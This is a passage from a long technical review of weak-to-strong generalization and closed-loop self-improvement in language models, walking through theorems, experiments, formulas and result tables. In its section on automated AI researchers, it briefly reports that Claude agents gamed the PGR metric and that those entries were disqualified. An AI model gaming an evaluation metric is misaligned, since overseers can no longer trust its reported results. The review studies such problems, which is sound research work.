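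Most tasks in the original experiment involve predicting a category rather than a number. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, using KL divergence as the misfit. Its student averages the predictions of many simple classifiers, such as 100, and minimises KL(student ‖ supervisor). Ordinary fine-tuning minimises KL(supervisor ‖ student) and adjusts the whole network, so neither theorem covers how Burns and colleagues trained their students.

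### What pretraining contributes

Both theorems assume that the student's internal features suit the task. Yao and colleagues examined when those features develop, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both open models, saved throughout pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family supervised each copy in judging which responses were more helpful or more harmless. The researchers trained only a linear layer on top of the student's frozen network.

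Students taken from early in pretraining, including the first 15 saved copies of Pythia, did not surpass their supervisor. With more pretraining, the students' accuracy rose past the supervisor's and then levelled off with some fluctuation. OLMo showed the same pattern. Since the students differed only in how much pretraining they had received, this is good evidence that the ability to surpass a supervisor comes from pretraining. However, the study covers only judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the same may not hold for mathematics or programming.

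Yao and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on true labels for each saved copy. On the harmlessness data, the classifier's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well Pythia students learned from weak labels. It predicted their success better than the model's pretraining loss did. Part of this correlation follows from the setup, because the student is also a linear classifier on the same features, trained on weak labels instead of true ones.

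In their mathematical model, pretraining gives the student a better starting point. The student has to find the right direction in a space with very many dimensions, where a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the right one. If pretraining brings the student close enough, the pull towards the right direction outweighs the supervisor's errors. The proof guarantees success only if the student starts within a small angle of the right direction, with a limit between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees depending on the type of network. In simulations, the student could start as far as about 50 degrees away and still succeed. Students that started close enough quickly surpassed the supervisor, but over long training they slowly drifted back towards its level.

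*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proved in more detail how weak labels can bring out a feature that pretraining has only partly identified. It studied small two-layer networks and a reward made up of several tasks, each depending on one direction in input space. Pretraining has narrowed each direction down to a smaller region for the student, but has not identified the direction itself. The supervisor has roughly the right direction for one task. The student generates its own inputs, the supervisor scores them, and training turns many of the student's neurons towards that direction.

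If the region has s dimensions, the number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5, however large the whole space is. One simulation used a 128-dimensional region of a 1,024-dimensional space. Neurons for the target task that started out reasonably well placed reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 means the right direction and 0 means perpendicular to it. Neurons for a second task stayed at about 1.0, so the student kept its other ability. When the student was fine-tuned on true scores instead, the second task's neurons moved towards the first task, which damaged what they had learned. This doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones, because the two methods also used different inputs and processed the scores differently.

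The proof explains elicitation better than it explains how a student can surpass its supervisor. The supervisor's error limits how accurately the student can learn the target direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as better because it learns the task and keeps abilities that the specialised supervisor never had. In the experiment with GPT-4 models, however, the student did better than its supervisor on the same questions.

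### Methods found by AI agents

The largest reported gain comes from an experiment that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base in comparing chat responses, and human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 while AI agents reached 0.97. The researchers tuned four existing approaches: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques for the supervisor. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

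One of their methods, EM Posterior, corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better response, using several wordings and both orders of the responses. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of question and combines the student's choices with the supervisor's labels using Bayes' rule.

Suppose the student gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions, the chance that A is better becomes

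(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the corrected label still favours A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.31, and the label favours B. The student trains on these corrected labels. Its new predictions then improve the estimates of the supervisor's reliability, and the process repeats once more. The method has no true labels from which to learn the error rates. It chooses the rates that best explain the weak labels, given what the student already believes. This method reached a PGR of 0.78.

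A method that reached 0.93 relies even less on the supervisor. A model that judges quality should pick the same response when the two responses swap places. The method searches the student's internal activity for a signal with this property. The signal separates good responses from bad ones but doesn't show which group is which, so the method picks the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then gives more weight to training examples on which the signal and the supervisor agree.

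After a first round of training, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves towards those that raise the average of

(1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

where p₁ is the student's probability that response A is better, and p₂ is its probability for the response in the same position after the swap. A student that gives A 0.9 in both orders has p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, and scores 0.8. One that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first has p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, and scores only 0.16. No label enters this formula. A student could also be confident, consistent and wrong, so the method works only if the earlier steps have pointed it in the right direction.

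These results are hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly all of a strong model's knowledge. But EleutherAI studied other models and tasks, and warned that its negative results might not hold elsewhere.

### How far the gains carry over

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports the two best methods' results on other tasks. The best reached a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 for judging computer code, about double the human-tuned result. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relies on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

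Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4. They tried EM Posterior, which Anthropic's summary calls the most effective method, but the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the two responses were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice of A or B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would draw out more of what it knows. One attempt isn't enough to show that these methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work on them.

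The experiment also relied on true labels more than the phrase "weak supervision" suggests. The agents couldn't see the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed using the labels. This inflates the winning score. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.8 and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best would score about 0.9. The result in mathematics suggests that luck accounts for little of the best method's success. Still, a developer who had only a weak supervisor couldn't have compared the methods this way, so might not have found the good one. The agents also gamed the metric in several ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this.

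In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This approach also depends on reliable scores. The agents could tell from public benchmarks when they were making progress, but people supervising a more capable model may not be able to tell.

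### Which model was strong to begin with?

In the experiments with GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen3 students, the student was more capable than its supervisor before it saw any weak labels. It was larger, had been pretrained with more computation, and could often already do much of the task. Burns and colleagues found that on many language tasks, their largest models could nearly match fine-tuning with only five truly labeled examples in the prompt. In the agents' method that searches for a consistent signal, the supervisor's most important contribution is to show which side of that signal means "better".

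Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make correct answers easier to read from the student's internal activity, even when many of the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a base model's internal activity, using true labels, and it averaged 72% on a selection of the language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a classifier trained the same way averaged 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%.

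This is elicitation, in which training draws out an ability the student already has. The supervisor doesn't become stronger, and the student's lead over it comes from pretraining. The results are useful to a developer who has a capable model but can't reliably judge its work. They are much less useful to a developer whose best model is the weak one, who would first have to pretrain a better student. The chain of chess models has the same limitation, since each model was larger than the one before it.

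### Would it work for people supervising stronger models?

The experiments are meant to represent people supervising models more capable than themselves, but Burns and colleagues raise two objections to that comparison. The first is that the student may have seen the answers during pretraining, since the text contains many science questions and arguments about ethics written by people who are much better at these tasks than a small model. A model with abilities beyond any person's would have no such examples to draw on, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out.

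In one experiment, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised image models that had learned from pictures without category labels. These student models still did much better than AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen anyone perform the task. But this evidence is only partial. Pictures of dogs resemble one another, so pretraining can group them without labels. It is less clear that pretraining would separate safe from unsafe computer code as neatly.

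The second objection is that people's mistakes differ from those of small models. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The student might then learn to imitate its supervisor as easily as it learns to answer correctly, and it would lose the advantage that made these experiments work. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial errors and found that students gained less when the errors were easier to imitate. The confidence loss could still help in those cases.

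That is somewhat reassuring, but artificial errors may not resemble human ones, and the weak labels in the main experiments all came from small models. Burns and colleagues suggest a closer test, having third-graders supervise the strongest models available.

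## Can a weaker model help without being copied?

A weaker model can improve a stronger one even if its answers are too often wrong to serve as labels. It can demonstrate how to approach a task, supply a poor answer to compare with a worse one, comment on the stronger model's attempts, or show which mistakes are easy to make. These are all easier for the weak model than producing correct labels, but most of the experiments still used correct answers at some stage.

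### Worked solutions from a weaker reasoner

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned strong models on step-by-step solutions from much weaker ones, a method they call W2SR. The student does imitate the weak model's text, but the aim is for it to learn the habit of reasoning at length, and the answers matter less.

The weak models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and another team had already trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers. Each generated one solution to every problem in the harder part of the MATH training set. The table gives average percentage scores across four mathematics tests and one science test for three students that learned from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model averaged 30.9%.

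| Student | Before | All solutions | Only solutions with correct answers | GRPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 | 59.6 |

All three students ended well above the weak model. The unfiltered solutions gave the smallest student 80% of GRPO's gain over the student's starting point, but gave the larger two only 36% and 31%. Keeping only solutions with correct answers raised these shares to 108%, 59% and 58%, but this filter requires an answer key.

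Yuan and colleagues' headline figure of 94% applies only to the smallest student on MATH-500, with the filter. They calculate it the same way as PGR, with GRPO as the ceiling: (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94, where 59.0% is the weak model's score. Without the filter, the student scored 71.2%, and the same formula gives 0.58.

Larger teachers helped more. The 32-billion-parameter student averaged 58.7% after training on all the solutions of a 14-billion-parameter model. But that teacher had scored 54.7%, and the student had scored 38.9% before this training. The teacher was smaller but stronger, so the result is close to ordinary distillation.

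W2SR takes little training time once a weak reasoner exists. The smallest student needed a tenth of GRPO's training time when it trained on all the weak reasoner's solutions, and a twenty-fifth when it trained on only the correct ones. Someone still has to train the weak reasoner, and that training seems to matter more than the reasoner's size. A 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning scored 42.5% on AMC, a set of competition problems, while the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner scored 27.5%. But the smallest student scored 67.2% on MATH-500 after training on the large model's solutions and 71.2% after training on the small reasoner's.

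### Do wrong solutions help?

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong final answers. The smallest student's average still rose from 30.7% to 43.8%, slightly less than when it trained on all the solutions. A long solution can reach a wrong answer because of one slip and still contain many sound steps that are useful for training.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* illustrates this with a problem that asks for the last digit of a large count. The weak model found the right formula, the sum of (n + 1)¹⁰ for n from 1 to 10, but miscalculated one digit and answered 0. The trained student correctly answered 5, and the researchers say it kept the teacher's structure and fixed its arithmetic. However, the student had learned to write a tidy argument that was still wrong, because it used n¹⁰ instead of (n + 1)¹⁰. Its answer was correct only because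 the two sums share every term except 1¹⁰ and 11¹⁰, which both end in 1.

Part of the improvement probably comes from a change in answer format. Before training, the smallest student scored 14.1% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the same model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from coin-toss rewards, more than the 18.8 points it gained here from filtered solutions. This objection applies less to the larger students' gains, but those students also belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

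Training on a weaker model's solutions doesn't always help. The smallest student's MATH-500 score fell from 60.2% to 52.0% when it trained on unfiltered solutions from a half-billion-parameter reasoner. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) had found a similar problem a year earlier in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*. Llama2-70b scored 10.0% on MATH after training on solutions from the much smaller Gemma-2b, which itself scored 11.6%.

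Yang and colleagues trained Llama2-70b, the student, only on grade-school math problems where it and Gemma agreed on the final answer. It scored 60.1% on GSM8K, compared with 29.0% when trained on all the problems. But it already scored 56.5% without training, when its prompt included four of Gemma's solutions. In a second stage, the researchers treated the student's most common answer as correct and trained it to prefer that answer to a conflicting one from Gemma. This raised one version of the student from 56.0% to 64.5%. The student saw no answer key, although Gemma had first learned from 7,000 problems with correct solutions.

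### A weak answer and a weaker one

That second stage trains the student to move away from the weak model's answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took both the better and the worse answer from weak models. They propose that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if neither is as good as its own.

They first tested this on the number of bold headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. The researchers then trained it on responses with only two or three.

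| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation lowered the number of headings the model wrote towards three. Preference training with the DPO loss taught it that more headings are better, and it wrote far more than any example in the data had.

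Geng and colleagues then tried to improve a real model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averaged 57.2% on 11 tests. For each prompt, a small model wrote the preferred response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one. Nobody judged the individual pairs. For comparison, the last row shows training on the original Tülu 3 data, for which GPT-4o chose among responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters.

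| Preferred over rejected | Preferred model's score | Rejected model's score | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The averages include some help from models better than the student. On MATH, which tests competition mathematics, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1%, about twice the student's 31.2%. GSM8K is a cleaner test. There, a pair of models that both scored below the student, at 66.2% and 39.2%, raised its score from 76.0% to 79.8%. When the student imitated Qwen models' responses directly, it improved only if the Qwen model was the better one.

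### Why the difference can point upwards

Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for simple yes-or-no classifiers. Picture each classifier as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The correct rule is an arrow too, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between them:

accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

When a student imitates a teacher, its arrow moves towards the teacher's. When it is trained to prefer one teacher's labels to another's, its arrow moves in the direction of the preferred teacher's arrow minus the other's. In the example below, the student makes one kind of mistake and both teachers make a different kind.

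| Arrow | Towards the truth | Student's mistake | Teachers' mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | 0.5 | 0 | 0.87 | 66.7% |
| Worse teacher | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | 56.4% |
| Student + better teacher | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 78.3% |
| Student + (better − worse) | 1.1 | 0.6 | −0.11 | 83.9% |

A student that imitates the better teacher learns its mistake along with its knowledge, and gets slightly worse. Taking the difference between the two teachers cancels most of the mistake they share, and what remains points mainly towards the truth. Two models from the same family probably share many mistakes, which may be why such pairs work well.

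Mistakes that the teachers don't share remain in the difference. In a space with many dimensions, these mistakes are usually almost at right angles to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. But a student that trains for too long learns them, so the theorem covers only a limited amount of training. The heading experiment also had no natural stopping point, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

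Training a student to prefer a better answer to a worse one can also harm it. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Wider gaps in quality between the paired responses generally gave larger gains, up to about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both models' responses were much better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both, so the researchers suspect that the student unlearned good behaviour.

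### Failed attempts by weaker agents

Comparing better and worse attempts at a task can also show an agent which decision mattered. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 agent attempted each task several times, and the environment scored every attempt. The researchers merged attempts that began with the same actions into a tree, so each fork marked a choice after which some attempts went better than others. A 13-billion-parameter agent then learned to prefer the better branch at each fork.

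On ALFWorld's household tasks, this agent earned an average reward of 56.0, compared with 44.8 for the weak agent and 51.5 for a 13-billion-parameter agent trained on expert demonstrations. In a separate test with Llama 3 8B, pairs taken from forks raised the reward from 59.7 to 61.9, while random pairs of better and worse attempts raised it only to 60.4. Imitating the best path found by searching the tree did better, at 65.7, so comparing failures directly with successes wasn't the most effective use of the tree. The weak agent had learned from expert demonstrations before it explored, and the method needs a score for every attempt.

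### Comments from a weaker critic

A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution ignores one of its conditions. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a weak model can help a strong one in this way. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it.

Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, commented on the answers of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions, the share of correct first answers rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of 60 AIME problems by itself, but its comments raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

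To see how much a comment's content matters, the researchers also reused a single comment for all of the model's answers to each question. They used the correct answers to pick helpful and misleading comments where such comments existed. The table gives pass@16 in percent.

| Comment | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 77.8 | 83.8 |
| Written for each answer | 90.8 | 90.4 |
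| One helpful comment, reused | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| One random comment, reused | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| One misleading comment, reused | 88.0 | 83.3 |

A misleading comment removed the whole benefit on GPQA Diamond but left most of it on IFEval, so much of the IFEval benefit probably came from having a second try at the task. Testing a model that revised its answers without any comment would separate the effect of the second try from the effect of the comment, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

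Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the comments:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model comments on each answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer after reading the comment.
4. The algorithm keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model trains on its original answers, and learns to give each token the probability it would have given after reading the comment.

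The last step is the same self-distillation that SDPO applies to error messages. The strong model writes new answers in every round, so the comments address its current mistakes.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still 68.7% at the end of training. The science results were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 129 questions with comments from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3%, a final gain of about one question. Finding the peak required the answers to the test questions.

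The method also needs correct answers during training, for step 4. A useless comment can still pass the correctness check, since the revised answer may be correct only because the original was already correct. The reported results don't compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same answers, so it is unclear how much the comments add.

### Mistakes from an earlier checkpoint

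The weak model can also be an earlier copy of the student. Late in fine-tuning, a model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct next token on most training examples. Further training then changes little, because the loss pushes a wrong token down only in proportion to its probability.

*Weak-Driven Learning* strengthens this push with a method called WMSS. It runs the current model and an earlier, less certain checkpoint on the same text and mixes their logits:

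z_mix = λ × z_strong + (1 − λ) × z_weak

Training uses the usual next-token loss, computed on the mixture. It updates both copies, and the developer keeps only the strong one.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The strong copy's logit for the correct token is 5 higher than for the wrong one, and the weak copy's is 1 higher. Alone, the strong copy gives the wrong token a probability of 0.007. With λ at 0.5, the gap in the mixture is 3, and the wrong token's probability is 0.047. The strong copy receives half of the push from the mixture, which is about 3.5 times what it would get alone. A checkpoint that spread its probability evenly over all tokens would also enlarge the push, but a real checkpoint concentrates the push on the wrong tokens to which the model once gave substantial probability.

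WMSS also chooses examples by comparing how uncertain the two copies are. With the same two passes of training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 64.2% on seven mathematics tests after ordinary fine-tuning and 69.1% with WMSS. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the scores were 66.9% and 72.8%. On three of the tests, choosing examples this way raised the smaller model's average from 54.4% to 56.3%, mixing logits alone raised it to 58.2%, and using both raised it to 59.9%. These are single runs, and one of the three tests is an AIME, where the model's gain is two problems.

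The checkpoint has to differ enough from the current model, because mixing two nearly identical models changes almost nothing. The benefit also runs out, since in a longer run most scores levelled off and one fell after the third pass. Most importantly, the loss always includes the correct next token, so the model surpasses its earlier self but not its supervisor.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the weak model must provide | Where correct answers came in |
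|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions (W2SR) | Step-by-step reasoning, which can help even when the final answer is wrong | In training the weak reasoner, and in the optional filter |
| Contrast (delta learning) | Two sets of answers whose order of quality is known | Nowhere in building the pairs |
| Comments | Comments that don't mislead | In checking every revised answer |
| Earlier checkpoint (WMSS) | Plausible mistakes | In every training example |

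Contrast is the most promising of the four methods for a developer who has questions but no answers. The developer needs to know which model is better, and size is a good guide within one family. GPT-4o chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, and training on GPT-4o's choices gave about the same result as choosing by size.

The developer of the strongest model always has a weaker one to compare it with. Geng and colleagues tested this case by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average on eight tests rose from 63.9% to 64.3%. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 63.2%. The 0.4-point gain was far smaller than the 6.2 points that Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained using another family's models.

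## Can a model improve using only its own judgement?

A model can improve for a while by training on its own judgements, as long as it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The gains are usually smaller than those from true labels, and they often reverse if training goes on too long. In this method, called closed-loop self-improvement, the developer supplies only questions, and the model being trained supplies every answer, label and score. Absolute Zero doesn't qualify because Python computes its answers.

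### Checking better than producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain from its own checking. A model writes many answers to each question and scores them, and the researchers give more weight to the answers with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting improvement in quality:

gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average true quality of the answers. The checker's score for an answer is û_g, and w turns that score into a weight. f[w(û_g)] is f's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by its weight, and the results rescaled so they sum to 1. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

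Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its own check accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted answers are correct, 17 points more than before the check. If the check accepted 60% of both kinds, the accepted answers would still be 40% correct, and training on them would achieve nothing. A developer without known correct answers can't measure these acceptance rates, so can't tell in advance which case applies.

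Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from base models of many sizes. On mathematics, the larger models had a positive gap, but the smallest had almost none, even though they solved some of the problems. When models reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the gap, measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining.

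Surprisingly, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own solutions to small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a completed grid is easy in principle. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting solutions by its own checks added 17.0 points. On trivia questions, the same model was right 41.5% of the time, but no model of any size gained even one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either.

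### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, which means moving probability towards the answers that the model itself scores highest. If r_self is the model's score for its own answer, a fully sharpened model gives

ŷ(x) = the answer y with the highest r_self(y | x)

The simplest score is the log-probability that the original model π gives the whole answer. Reinforcement learning with this reward, and with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, leads to

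π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) × exp( log π(y | x) / β ) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

When β is 1, training squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A smaller β moves even more probability to the first answer.

A model that always chooses its most probable next token can miss its most probable complete answer. Suppose an answer begins with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). After A, two endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.30. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. The model would choose A first and miss this more probable answer.

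Huang and colleagues tested the idea by sampling 50 answers and keeping the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing token by token. It works when correct answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, as they did for Phi-3.5-Mini on mathematics. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also helped some of the models give better answers without the extra sampling.

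### What self-made data can't contain

The objection from the data-processing inequality still applies, since a model's own outputs can't give it new information. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) gives a statistical version of the argument. If a second dataset contains nothing about the truth that the first doesn't, anyone estimating the truth from the second could do at least as well using only the first.

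The argument compares the second dataset with the best possible use of the first, and a language model is far from making the best use of its training data. A model may be unable to give the answer to 47 × 86 immediately, but able to work out that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282 and add them to get 4,042. If it trains on that result, it may learn to give the answer directly. The arithmetic it knew already implied the answer, so training added no information but made the information easier to use. By contrast, if the pretraining text left out the birthplace of an obscure poet, further sampling and checking can't supply it, because it doesn't follow from anything else the model knows.

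Repeated self-training can also lose information. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) proves this for linear regression, where each round of training on the previous round's predictions removes some noise and some of the real pattern. Early rounds can remove mostly noise, but later ones remove mainly the pattern, so the error falls to a minimum and then rises.

### When the most common answer is wrong

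A model can judge its answers by taking a vote among them. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) samples a group of answers to a question and gives a reward of 1 to each one that matches the most common answer. It needs no answer key, so a developer can train on the test questions themselves.

Consider two problems on which the model is uncertain:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average accuracy |
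|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, before training | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Most common wrong answer, before training | 35% | 45% | – |
| Right answer, after full sharpening | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average rises by 15 points, so a benchmark would show a clear improvement. But after training, the model would never solve problem B, however many times it tried, whereas before training it would have found the right answer within ten attempts 97% of the time.

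He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that repeated updates lead to this outcome. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. One update, carried to its optimum, multiplies the probability of every response with that answer by e^(1/β) and rescales:

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / ( p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β at 1, the probability of the wrong answer to problem B rises from 45% to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. In practice, each update moves the probability only part of the way to the formula's value, so it rises more slowly. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes it more likely.

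A softer reward can reduce the harm. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) compares a strict vote with a reward equal to each answer's share of the samples. When the majority is wrong, the softer reward is guaranteed to correlate better with the truth only if the right answer is at least as common as every other minority answer. On problem B, suppose five other wrong answers each have 5%. The strict vote then has a correlation of −0.59 with correctness. The softer reward's correlation is about −0.02, so it no longer strongly favours wrong answers, but it doesn't help the model find the right one.

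### Judging quality and confidence

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, which rules out essays and advice. A self-rewarding model instead writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains to prefer the ones it scored higher. The improved model then writes and scores the responses in the next round. Self-rewarding helped in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but every other kind of training they tested did better.

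Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analysed a simplified version in which the reward is the model's log-probability for its response. They showed that one round can fail if the original model spreads its probability widely. The key quantity is

κ = average of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

If every token in a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, and κ is about 38,000. In the worst case, one round with about that many samples can't reliably produce a model that gives its own best response a probability above one half. Over several rounds, the influence of a poor start shrinks exponentially. However, the theorem concerns whether a model becomes confident and consistent, which can happen even when its answer is wrong.

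Intuitor rewards confidence directly. Its reward, called self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance:

r(x, y) = (1 / |y|) × Σ_t KL( U ‖ π(· | x, y_1, …, y_t₋₁) )

where U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary and |y| is the length of the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a reward of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The method assumes that a model is more confident when it is right.

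### How close does self-judgement come to true labels?

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is lying and Bob must be a knight. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes a puzzle harder.

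The basic method has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. With a different prompt, the same model judges each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counts as good if at least 60% of the verdicts are "correct", and as bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". The algorithm discards the rest.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones.

In a second version of the method, the model also explains what is wrong with a solution and then revises it. Each training pair consists of a solution that the model rejected and the next revision, which it accepted. For both methods, the training puzzles involved two or three people and the test puzzles involved two to eight. The table gives accuracy in percent for three Gemma 3 models. For the basic method, it shows the result with the best of four acceptance thresholds.

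| Training | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| Own verdicts | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Own verdicts and revisions | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| True labels, one round | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

The 12-billion-parameter model used its own revisions to get 87% of the gain that true labels provide. The 4-billion-parameter model got 72%, and the smallest model gained nothing from revision.

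More training helped the middle model a little. Three rounds on the same puzzles brought it to 44.1%, and training on easy puzzles followed by harder ones brought it to 44.8%. With true labels, the model reached 53.3% in the same easy-to-hard order. The gap was widest on puzzles with four or five people, where the model scored 49.7% using its own verdicts in both stages and 60.9% when the second stage used true labels. Qi and colleagues report only a single round of true labels for the 12-billion-parameter model, so its near tie might not hold after a second round.

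The results also depend on choices that a developer without labels couldn't make well. In the third round on the same puzzles, one acceptance threshold raised the model's score from 43.3% to 44.1%, while the other three lowered it to between 40.4% and 42.6%. When a 27-billion-parameter model judged puzzle solutions, its accuracy ranged from 68% to 90% depending on the prompt's wording.

### Why the smallest model hardly improved

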